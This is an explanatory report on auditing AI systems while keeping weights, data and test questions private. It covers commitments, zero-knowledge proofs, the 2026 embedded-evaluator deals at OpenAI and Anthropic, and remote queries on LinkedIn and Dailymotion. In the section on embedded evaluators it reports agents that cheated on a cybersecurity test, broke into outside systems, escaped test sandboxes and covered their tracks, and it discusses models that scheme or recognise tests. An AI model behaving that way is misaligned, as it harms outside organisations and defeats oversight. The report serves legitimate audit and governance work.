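# Verifying claims about AI systems without giving third parties the model or its data

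## What an outside check needs to see and what the owner keeps secret

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system by someone other than its maker. A regulator may want to know whether a hiring tool scores men and women alike. A publisher may ask whether a company trained its model on the publisher's books, and a hospital may ask whether a diagnostic system is as accurate as the seller claims. An auditor is any outside party that checks such a claim, including researchers and commercial evaluators. The model owner is the company or public body that holds the system and wants to keep parts of it secret.

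Most of the evidence is on the owner's computers, and owners are reluctant to share it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a dispute, still unresolved in November 2026, in which auditors ask for more access and companies resist, citing trade secrecy and privacy. Techniques from cryptography and chip design can avoid part of this dispute by letting an auditor learn the answer to an agreed question without receiving the evidence behind it.

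A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its developers choose the function's layout (the architecture), then run a program that uses examples (the training data) to adjust millions or billions of internal numbers (the model weights) until the outputs are good. Most commercial models run on the owner's servers, and customers send questions and receive answers through an application programming interface (API).

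### What an AI company holds

The weights are the owner's most valuable secret, because anyone who copies them has the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars; *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives hundreds of millions for computing, data and engineering together. A thief avoids that cost and can also run the model without its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. However, ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level can withstand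 conventional attacks but remains exposed to espionage by technically advanced states.

Stolen weights may be worth less than the cost of training suggests. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that newer systems may spend much of their computing power when they answer, and a thief would still have to pay for that. If so, running a stolen model at the scale of a leading company would cost well over what the original training did. The argument is weaker for a thief who needs only a few dangerous answers.

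*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes several tests that an auditor can run with a model's weights but not with questions and answers alone. The auditor can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards failure, where an outsider has to guess. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether abilities that the developer tried to remove come back. Another of the paper's examples is testing whether a model panders to users' politics. By asking questions, an auditor can collect cases in which the model does not pander, but cannot rule out that it does so elsewhere. There would be much stronger evidence that it does not pander if its internal state contained no information about whether the user was conservative or liberal.

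How much access an auditor needs to a model's internals depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each network's depth of access to the target model, number of queries and size. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access in estimating a fairness gap (the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups). Deeper access was decisive in detecting a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to a single internal layer brought the crucial gain in detecting lies by four open language models. The fairness and manipulation tests used small classifiers the researchers built themselves, so those two results may not carry over to large commercial models.

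A rival who learns a model's architecture and training methods gets more performance from the same hardware. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that progress in algorithms, to which architecture contributes, halves the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. FlashAttention, a faster way of carrying out one step inside such models, had a claimed speed-up of 7.6 times. OpenAI left the architecture out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing the competitive landscape as one reason. An auditor who knows the architecture and training methods can form hypotheses about why a model misbehaves. For instance, if the people who rated its answers during training were an unrepresentative group, the auditor knows which social biases to look for. Access to the source code, which is part of the same know-how, mostly saves an auditor work, since, as Casper and colleagues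 note, the developer may have spent weeks or months finding the settings for further training.

Owners may keep training data secret to protect it from competitors, since some of it is expensive, especially human ratings of model answers, and some comes from services that only the owner runs. They may also keep it secret because it contains personal details, or copyrighted works whose discovery would lead to a lawsuit. Auditors want to see the data partly to find such problems. Researchers who could inspect widely used open datasets found hateful material and child abuse material that others had overlooked. The data also helps auditors interpret test scores. Bucknall and colleagues recall that GPT-4 impressed observers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a drawing language for scientific documents, which would be less impressive if the training data contained many such drawings.

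An auditor might also ask for internal records and interviews with staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists incident reports, risk assessments, board minutes, approval emails and logs of computing use among the relevant records. Most of this material would be of little use to a thief. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) rates governance documents as fairly low in security sensitivity, with embarrassment as the main danger, and rates the material needed to check the model itself as the most sensitive. Yet internal records provide information that inspecting a model cannot. They show whether the company followed its own release procedure, and logs of computing use can reveal a large undisclosed training run.

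*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives a rule of thumb that the stronger an auditor's access, the closer the auditor is to being able to rebuild the system. Even the weakest form, ordinary API access, carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which outsiders used it to infer characteristics of a model, extract pieces of its training data and train a cheaper imitation on its answers. The imitation technique, called distillation, became a diplomatic matter in July 2026. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported that senior American officials wanted to retaliate against Chinese companies for "stealing" in this way, though nobody knew how much of the Chinese models' ability came from it. An owner worried about copying therefore has to consider what the model's answers reveal, even if the weights are secure.

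### Secrets on the other side

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. If the owner sees the questions, they can end up in the next round of training, and the model then scores well from memory. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons may also be dangerous in themselves. The ordinary way of testing a commercial model exposes the questions, since each one is sent to the owner's server. Some owners promise certain customers that they will retain nothing, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an auditor could verify this. To avoid exposing their fully private questions, the makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set.

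Knowing how a test works can be enough to spoil it. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed and engine running time, and weakened the emission controls at all other times. An AI company would not need such software, since it usually knows which tests are under way and controls the system throughout.

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict in set notation. P<sub>M</sub> is what the model owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P<sub>E</sub> and R<sub>M</sub> are the same with the roles exchanged. A mutual privacy problem arises when P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> are both non-empty. The second overlap is less obvious, because owners rarely need the test questions themselves. But they do want assurance that the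 evaluator stays within agreed bounds and handles secrets carefully, and the easiest way to get it is to watch the evaluation. One argument for allowing this is that owners may be able to help. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour had it known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept the point but would still rather give the evaluator more information than let the owner see the test.

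The remaining party is users and bystanders, whose messages and habits fill the logs that an auditor of a chatbot or a recommendation system would most like to read. Some of the relevant data is not held by the owner. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* gives the example of a film service that has records of what it recommended before bedtime but not of how the viewer slept. Whoever holds the health records has a duty to the patients and no reason to give the records to a film service.

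### Four questions inside "verification"

When a company announces that "independent experts verified our model," it may mean several things, because "verified" covers four separate questions. A check can answer some of them well and leave the others open.

1. Did the check run on the right model? The owner may have put forward a more cautious version than the one the claim is about.
2. Did the computation run correctly? Someone had to feed in the test cases and count the results, and if that was the owner, the reported score could be an invention.
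3. Was the test a fair one? The cases may be too easy or unrepresentative, or the model may have met them in training.
4. Is the checked model the one in use? An owner can pass an honest test on Monday and deploy something else on Tuesday.

Owners have a commercial motive to mislead on the first and last questions. Bucknall and colleagues observe that what makes a model useful to customers can conflict with what makes it do well in an audit, so an owner gains by showing auditors one version and giving customers another. They also note that an arbitrary identifier for each version would help without revealing anything about the model, provided someone can check that the identifier is accurate. Customers have the same difficulty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a client of a cloud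 service has no guarantee that an answer is correct or that the intended model produced it.

Technical work covers the four questions unevenly. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) sets six security goals for an audit system built on secure hardware. The goals require evidence of which model the audit used, which approved test produced the result, and whether a later answer to a user came from the audited model. They closely match the first, second and fourth questions, but they do not cover the quality of the test. The auditor and regulator agree on the test beforehand, and the system guarantees that this test ran, whether or not it is a good one. Cryptography cannot determine whether a thousand questions about loan applications represent the people who apply for loans. It can help with the timing of the test, which is one part of fairness. If the auditor draws the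 test cases after the owner has fixed the model (fresh test data), the owner cannot have fitted the model to them.

### Commitments

Enforcing such an order of events requires proof that a secret file existed on a certain date and has not changed since. A commitment provides this proof, usually with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, a file containing only the word "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, while a file containing only "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

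Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March and publishes the hash of the weights file. In June a court asks to see the model as it stood in March. The company gives the file to a court expert, who computes its hash and compares it with the published one. If the hashes match, the file is the one from March, because changing even a single weight would have changed the hash. Until June the public had only the 64-character hash, from which nobody could work out the weights.

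Cryptographers call the two properties binding (the owner cannot swap the file later) and hiding (the published value does not reveal the file). A bare hash hides the file well only when the file is hard to guess. If the secret is a yes or a no, an outsider can hash both and see which result matches the published value. To prevent this, the owner adds a long random number r to the message m and publishes c = H(m, r), where H is the hash function. The owner later opens the commitment by revealing m and r.

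Commitments are easy to make, and AI companies already use them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of hashes for software vulnerabilities that it has reported or plans to report. When it publishes the details of a vulnerability, readers can check them against the hash. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way to audit language model services in which the provider publishes a hash of its reference model at launch and keeps the model confidential. An auditor can also commit to a set of test questions before the owner announces a score.

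A commitment proves only a narrow claim. The owner could commit to a poor model or to one it never deploys. And in the court example, somebody did eventually see the weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes that last step. It shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. For example, an insurer that uses a model to decide claims might not want to show the model to anyone, even though the regulator requires it to be right in at least 92 per cent of cases.

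The insurer first publishes a commitment c to its weights w. The regulator then supplies D, a set of 10,000 past claims with their correct outcomes. The insurer runs the model on D and produces the result and a proof π of this statement: "I know weights w that match the commitment c, and a model with those weights decides at least 9,200 of the claims in D correctly." The regulator runs a program that checks π against c and D and accepts or rejects it.

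Completeness means that an honest insurer succeeds. If the statement is true and the insurer follows the procedure, the checking program accepts.

Soundness means that the insurer cannot prove a false statement using any realistic amount of computing power. If the model gets only 8,000 claims right, the insurer cannot produce a proof of a higher number that the program accepts. Many schemes achieve this with random challenges that a cheating insurer is unlikely to pass. If each challenge catches a cheat half the time, the chance of passing forty is 1 in 2<sup>40</sup>, or about one in a trillion.

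Zero knowledge means that the regulator learns from the proof that the statement is true and nothing more about w. The regulator can still learn something about w from the statement itself. If an insurer proved its exact decision on each of a million chosen claims, it would give away a good deal about its model, even though the proofs themselves leaked nothing more.

Of the four questions, the insurer's proof settles the second, and the commitment addresses the first by tying the proof to a specific model. The answer to the third depends on how the regulator chose D and whether the insurer had fixed its model before seeing D. The proof doesn't protect the regulator's secrets, because the insurer has to see D to run the model. Bucknall and colleagues make this objection to two published schemes for auditing by zero-knowledge proof. The fourth question stays open unless the insurer also proves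 that the committed model made each decision.

Proving that a model is accurate also doesn't show whether it discriminates. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla et al., 2024) gives the example of American health insurance, where the law limits insurers to a few factors when they set premiums, including age, location and tobacco use. Some of the permitted factors are good proxies for race and gender. Policharla et al. therefore want the proof to cover training too. They show that an owner can prove statistical properties of its dataset, prove that the model was trained on that dataset, and prove that the certified model answered every client's query. They did this for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use, and proving the training on a 4-gigabyte dataset took roughly 4,000 times as much computation as the training itself.

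### The other techniques in brief

- Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result from their secret inputs without showing them to each other.
- Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on encrypted data and return an encrypted result that only the holder of the key can read.
- In remote execution the auditor sends code to the owner's server and receives only the result that the owner has approved.
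- Differential privacy adds measured noise to a published result, so that the result barely depends on any one person's data.
- A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read, and hardware attestation is a statement signed by the chip about which code is running there.
- In sampled recomputation the owner commits to a record of its work, and the auditor picks a few pieces at random to check in full.

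### Privacy by design and privacy by promise

All of these are alternatives to an older arrangement in which the owner hands over the material and the auditor signs a contract. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) identify two problems with that arrangement in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. The copy problem is that whoever shares information gives up technical control over it, so only law or reputation limits what the recipient does with it. The bundling problem is that sharing one fact usually means sharing others too. Someone who shows a driver's licence to prove their age at a bar also reveals their name and address.

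An owner can hand over the material under a contract that governs its use (privacy by promise), or keep the material and give the recipient only the answer (privacy by design). OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for remote execution, considers promises close to unenforceable once the data has been shared. Casper and colleagues are less pessimistic, because financial auditors have long worked under confidentiality rules backed by legal penalties, and AI companies already run a similar risk with their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire. On this view, a well-regulated auditor adds little to the risk that companies already accept.

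Many real arrangements lie somewhere between the two. When an auditor reads files in a locked room at the company, the files stay there, but the auditor remembers their contents, so the company relies on a non-disclosure agreement to keep them secret. The research data centres of the American statistical agencies go further and come close to remote execution, with a building instead of software controlling access. A researcher enters without any electronic device, writes an analysis on a secure computer and leaves without the results. A member of staff then reviews the code, runs it and sends on the output.

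Technical safeguards also depend on trust. An enclave is only as secure as the chip maker's work, and remote execution protects the owner only if the reviewer notices when an innocent-looking query would leak the weights. These safeguards also suit some secrets better than others. An auditor can often answer a question about weights or datasets by running a program on them. But to find out whether managers overrode a safety review in the week before a launch, an auditor has to read emails and interview the people involved.

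## Outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and the case for sharing no secrets

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems, and who can read internal messages and interview staff as far as the company allows. OpenAI and Anthropic began admitting embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026. The terms they negotiated indicate which secrets an AI company will share under strong public pressure and which it will not.

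### The September pledges and a summer pilot

AI companies had mostly brought in outside testers shortly before a model's release. That came to seem too late in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a software company, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and got into the systems of outside organisations.

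In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement between the American government and several AI companies. The accord includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but does not specify how to conduct it.

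OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, it admitted one researcher each from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. They examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to CNA, they could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Both worked under escort, on OpenAI-issued devices that "never left the premises".

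OpenAI received a full 61-page internal report. The public received a broad summary on 22 October, and OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently tell readers in the pilot whether OpenAI had removed anything, though they said they expected more transparency in future.

### Control over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Measures under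 discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

A contract seen by Reuters bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely ask this of the firms they work with. But in an evaluation, the information a company most wants to protect may also be what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

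Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer pilot had been stricter about disclosing redactions.

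OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his statement that the company told him orally, without details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

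OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns and said that all three had mishandled sensitive information. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. The public statements do not settle who is right. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but in November OpenAI signed a new agreement with it.

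### The agreements of October and November

Anthropic acted first. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that the arrangement excludes the rest of METR, including researchers who collaborate with the six on other projects.

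METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic may demand redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but may also publish freely. Organisations in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

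OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in a post titled *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company. METR will set its own priorities in looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Transluce, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training.

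The post promises access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the post at length, along with Apollo's account of its own terms. Apollo is sending six people for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI limits their access to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable.

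Apollo's team may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish even an approved employee's statements only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also redact confidential evidence on which a conclusion rests, and Apollo may then explain how the redaction affects readers' ability to check that conclusion.

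Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

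### Reasons to leave the secrets with their owner

In all these arrangements, the company and the evaluator negotiate which secrets the evaluator may see. Many designers of technical checks start from a stricter rule, privacy by design, under which no sensitive data goes to any third party. The events of 2026 support some of the arguments for this rule better than others.

The copy problem is that an owner loses control over whatever it shares. Trade-secret law may let an owner sue whoever misuses a stolen training method, but a court cannot make a competitor forget it. The embedded arrangements protect files fairly well, since METR's team uses Anthropic's laptops and the devices in the OpenAI pilot stayed in the building. Memory is harder to control. Nobody can memorise billions of weights, but an engineer who has read a one-page description of a model's architecture will remember most of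 it, which would explain why Anthropic does not share architecture. If the allegation against the three dismissed researchers is true, confidential information reached an outside organisation through OpenAI's own staff, and dismissing them could not undo the disclosure.

The risk of copying is therefore a strong reason not to share know-how, but a weaker one for weights and datasets if evaluators work only on the owner's machines.

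Another argument for sharing no secrets is that each organisation that holds a secret is another place it can be stolen from. For illustration, if six organisations each had a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year, and the breaches were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98<sup>6</sup>, or about 11 per cent. Attackers do target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and another in which they systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident.

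Evaluators restrict access to confidential material. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted to a closed group within the organisation, and Apollo Research shares sensitive information with as few people as is practical. The embedded arrangements reduce the risk of theft further, because most of the material never reaches the evaluator's own computers. The evaluator still has notes and drafts, which can be sensitive too, since a detailed report on a company's safeguards would be useful to an attacker. The risk of theft is a much better argument against sending weights or user records to an auditor's server than against letting an auditor work in the company's office.

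Third-party evaluation also needs an auditor that the company trusts to keep its secrets and the public trusts to report bad news. The paper on ZkAudit, a cryptographic system for proving how a model was trained, says that such a trusted party is rarely practical. Anthropic asks for four things in an evaluator of its most advanced models: expertise, economic and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Its first choice illustrates how hard it is to find all four in one evaluator. In September it named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, which has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. Tom's Guide compares this arrangement with an open letter in which evaluators argue that nobody should evaluate a company with which they have other significant business.

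Goodfire's position at OpenAI raises a similar doubt. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the work resembles a contractor's. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in favour of its independence.

METR is the best counterexample. Both companies gave it access, and it reports raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it depends less on any one company's fees. But if both companies rely on the same non-profit, there are few such auditors. Regulators in many countries could not all use METR, and a start-up that sells a hiring tool probably won't attract an auditor of that standing. A cryptographic check requires less trust in the person who runs it, because anyone can rerun the checking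 program.

The strongest evidence from 2026 concerns influence over what evaluators publish. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access and "know that it comes at a cost". METR and Redwood have described that cost in their own work. They revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They stood by their findings and said that they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that when they drafted, edited and redacted the report, their judgement calls took into account the risk that a harsher report might deter companies from inviting evaluators in after the next serious incident. No contract clause required this of them. Evaluators who depend on a company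 for access have a reason to be careful about criticising it, and better publication terms, such as those METR later obtained at Anthropic, do not remove that reason.

A technical check removes only part of the company's influence. If both sides agree beforehand on the question and the form of the answer, the result contains no secrets, so the company cannot cite confidentiality as a reason to cut it. But the company still decides whether to allow the question, and in remote execution it also approves each result before releasing it. A law or a contract has to limit those powers.

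The embedded arrangements also do little to protect the evaluator's privacy, which is one side of the mutual privacy problem that Bucknall and colleagues describe. In the summer pilot, two researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, and the companies have discussed having staff watch the embedded teams. Under these conditions, a company can learn what the evaluators look for and prepare for the next visit. Some of the cryptographic methods hide the auditor's test questions as well as the owner's model.

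### What a person in the building can notice

One argument against the design goal is that someone has to choose a statement before anyone can prove it. The auditors who investigated the Hugging Face attack did not know at the start what they needed to ask. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they reported gaps in the data, and the investigation grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts, the records of what the agents had done, only on the last visit.

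If OpenAI had instead published a commitment to the first set of transcripts and proved in zero knowledge how many agents in that set had taken part in the attack, the proof could have been valid and the number still too low. A commitment fixes the contents of a file but doesn't show that the file is complete. The file could be incomplete even if the company left nothing out, since KJZZ reports that OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks.

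Hash chaining, a known technique, narrows this gap. The logging system stores a hash with each record i, h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub>, m<sub>i</sub>), where m<sub>i</sub> is the record and H is the hash function. If the company publishes the latest hash every hour, it cannot later delete or alter an earlier record without changing all the hashes that follow. Auditors could then detect a missing transcript without reading the others. But the company has to set up the chain before the incident, and the chain covers only what the system logged, so someone still has to notice when an agent acts through an unlogged channel.

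Evaluators can also learn things from conversation that they would not have thought to query. Von Arx values interviews with employees for that reason: "They tell you what you're missing." An engineer may mention that a test was run on an older version, or that a colleague objected to a release, and the evaluator can then look for the records. OpenAI's restrictions on staff contact are therefore more serious than they may appear. Apollo can follow up a remark from an approved employee, but the employees OpenAI did not approve may have the most uncomfortable things to say.

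Some evidence also disappears before most checks begin. Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model will not be enough to assess scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from its developers, because the model may have learned to recognise tests. Apollo therefore proposes that third parties study the training run itself, including intermediate checkpoints, the reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs. John Steidley of Palisade Research gives the example, in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, of a model that does well on a test of whether it lets people shut it down. Steidley says that only access to training data and evaluation logs can establish whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test.

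Brundage and colleagues make the general case for this kind of access. They accept that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential, but conclude that experts should see them under secure conditions because interpreting them takes expertise. Their four assurance levels range from time-limited audits to continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its agreement with METR, which it compares to stationing bank examiners permanently inside the largest banks. It wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, and proofs of individual statements would not give them that understanding.

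### Apollo's principles for embedded evaluation

Apollo Research published its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* on 30 September 2026. They centre on assessments that test specific claims and end in a public report. The developer claims that a system is safe in some respect, the evaluator examines the evidence for the claim from inside, and the public learns the result. In a companion post on scheming, Apollo names four claims that a developer's safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) has to make. The OpenAI pilot examines these four:

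1. Training did not reward the model for subversion, that is, for working against its developer's controls.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
3. The model has not attempted subversion while the company used it internally.
4. If the model did reason about subversion, the company could detect the reasoning.

To check such claims, Apollo asks for deep and persistent access equivalent to an employee's. TecnoAndroid reports that this includes all useful data, logs and documentation, even when the developer would prefer to hide something unfavourable. Apollo also considers it essential that evaluators may publicly describe the conditions and limits of their work. The OpenAI pilot allows this but gives far less access than Apollo asks for, since OpenAI chooses the employees and decides what it can't share. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first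 step.

Like cryptographic proof, an evaluation organised around claims starts from an exact statement, but none of Apollo's four claims is a calculation. To decide whether training rewarded subversion, a person has to look at what the model did and judge whether an action was subversive or merely clumsy. The third claim also depends on whether the logs captured everything the model did, the same problem METR and Redwood met in their investigation.

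However, some of the steps behind these claims are calculations. OpenAI could prove that the checkpoint Apollo tested came from the training run in question, that nobody had altered the logs since, or that a published rate of flagged incidents follows from those logs. Such proofs would help most where Apollo's terms are weak. OpenAI may redact the evidence behind a conclusion, leaving readers of the public report to take Apollo's word for it. A proof would let them check part of the conclusion without seeing the redacted evidence.

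## Remote queries on the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and Dailymotion

In 2023 four outside researchers studied the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and Dailymotion, a French video platform, without visiting either company or receiving a copy of its data. Instead, they used remote execution, in which each company ran the researchers' programs on its own servers and sent back only the results. Unlike an embedded evaluator, a researcher who works this way sees no internal documents and so learns few company secrets.

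### The Christchurch Call initiative

In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. A New Zealand government report concluded that material he found online contributed to his radicalisation. New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, responded with the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and internet companies. Its members promised, among other things, to review algorithms that might steer people towards terrorist content. According to *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, the resulting negotiations over how outsiders could examine those algorithms were complex because the platforms were concerned about privacy and trade secrets.

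A recommendation system chooses which posts or videos each user sees, based on that user's past clicks. In *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) explain why this might lead people towards extreme material. The system receives data only on how users respond to items it has chosen, so it can reinforce its earlier predictions and narrow the range of content each person is offered. They conclude that the best methods for studying such effects are those companies already use internally, which outsiders cannot use without the companies' help.

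In September 2022, New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter launched the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes. Microsoft pledged $500,000 for the research, according to OpenMined. OpenMined built the software and installed it at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and at Dailymotion. The first phase ended in November 2023.

Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia published the initiative's technical report in 2024. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) repeats the report's main results and lists all four as affiliated with OpenMined. Most of the evidence on how well the software worked therefore comes from OpenMined, which made it.

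### How a query reaches the data

The software is PySyft, a free library for the programming language Python. OpenMined demonstrates it in a tutorial on a log of texts written by GPT-2, an early language model. A query passes through seven steps:

1. The owner sets up a server on its own machines and loads the real log, together with a mock version that has the same columns and data types but invented values.
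2. The researcher opens an account on the server, reads the description of the log and downloads the mock version.
3. The researcher writes a program and tests it on the mock data. The tutorial's program scores the model's texts for toxicity.
4. The researcher submits the program and explains its purpose. PySyft ties the request to one named dataset, so approval for one log does not open another.
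5. The owner reads the program, tries it on the mock data and may ask for changes.
6. If the owner agrees, the program runs on the real log on the owner's server.
7. The researcher downloads the result, and the log stays where it is.

With an ordinary API, the company decides in advance which questions outsiders can ask. PySyft lets researchers write their own questions, much as the American research data centres do, but without having to travel.

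However, the owner learns everything about the query because it has to read the code. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that OpenMined is developing ways for researchers to keep their code private. In the tutorial, the owner also sees the real result before releasing it, so it can approve a program and then withhold the result if it dislikes it, unless a contract makes approval of the code binding.

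Dailymotion's data governance team reviewed every query by hand, while LinkedIn's server automatically limited how much each request could reveal about individuals. Beers and Toner write that the design spared Dailymotion and the researchers an extensive legal review. The British case study presents it as a benefit that the owner's staff can review code whenever it suits them, but this also means that a slow reviewer can hold up an audit. The first phase took about fourteen months from announcement to completion, including the time to build the software.

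### Differential privacy

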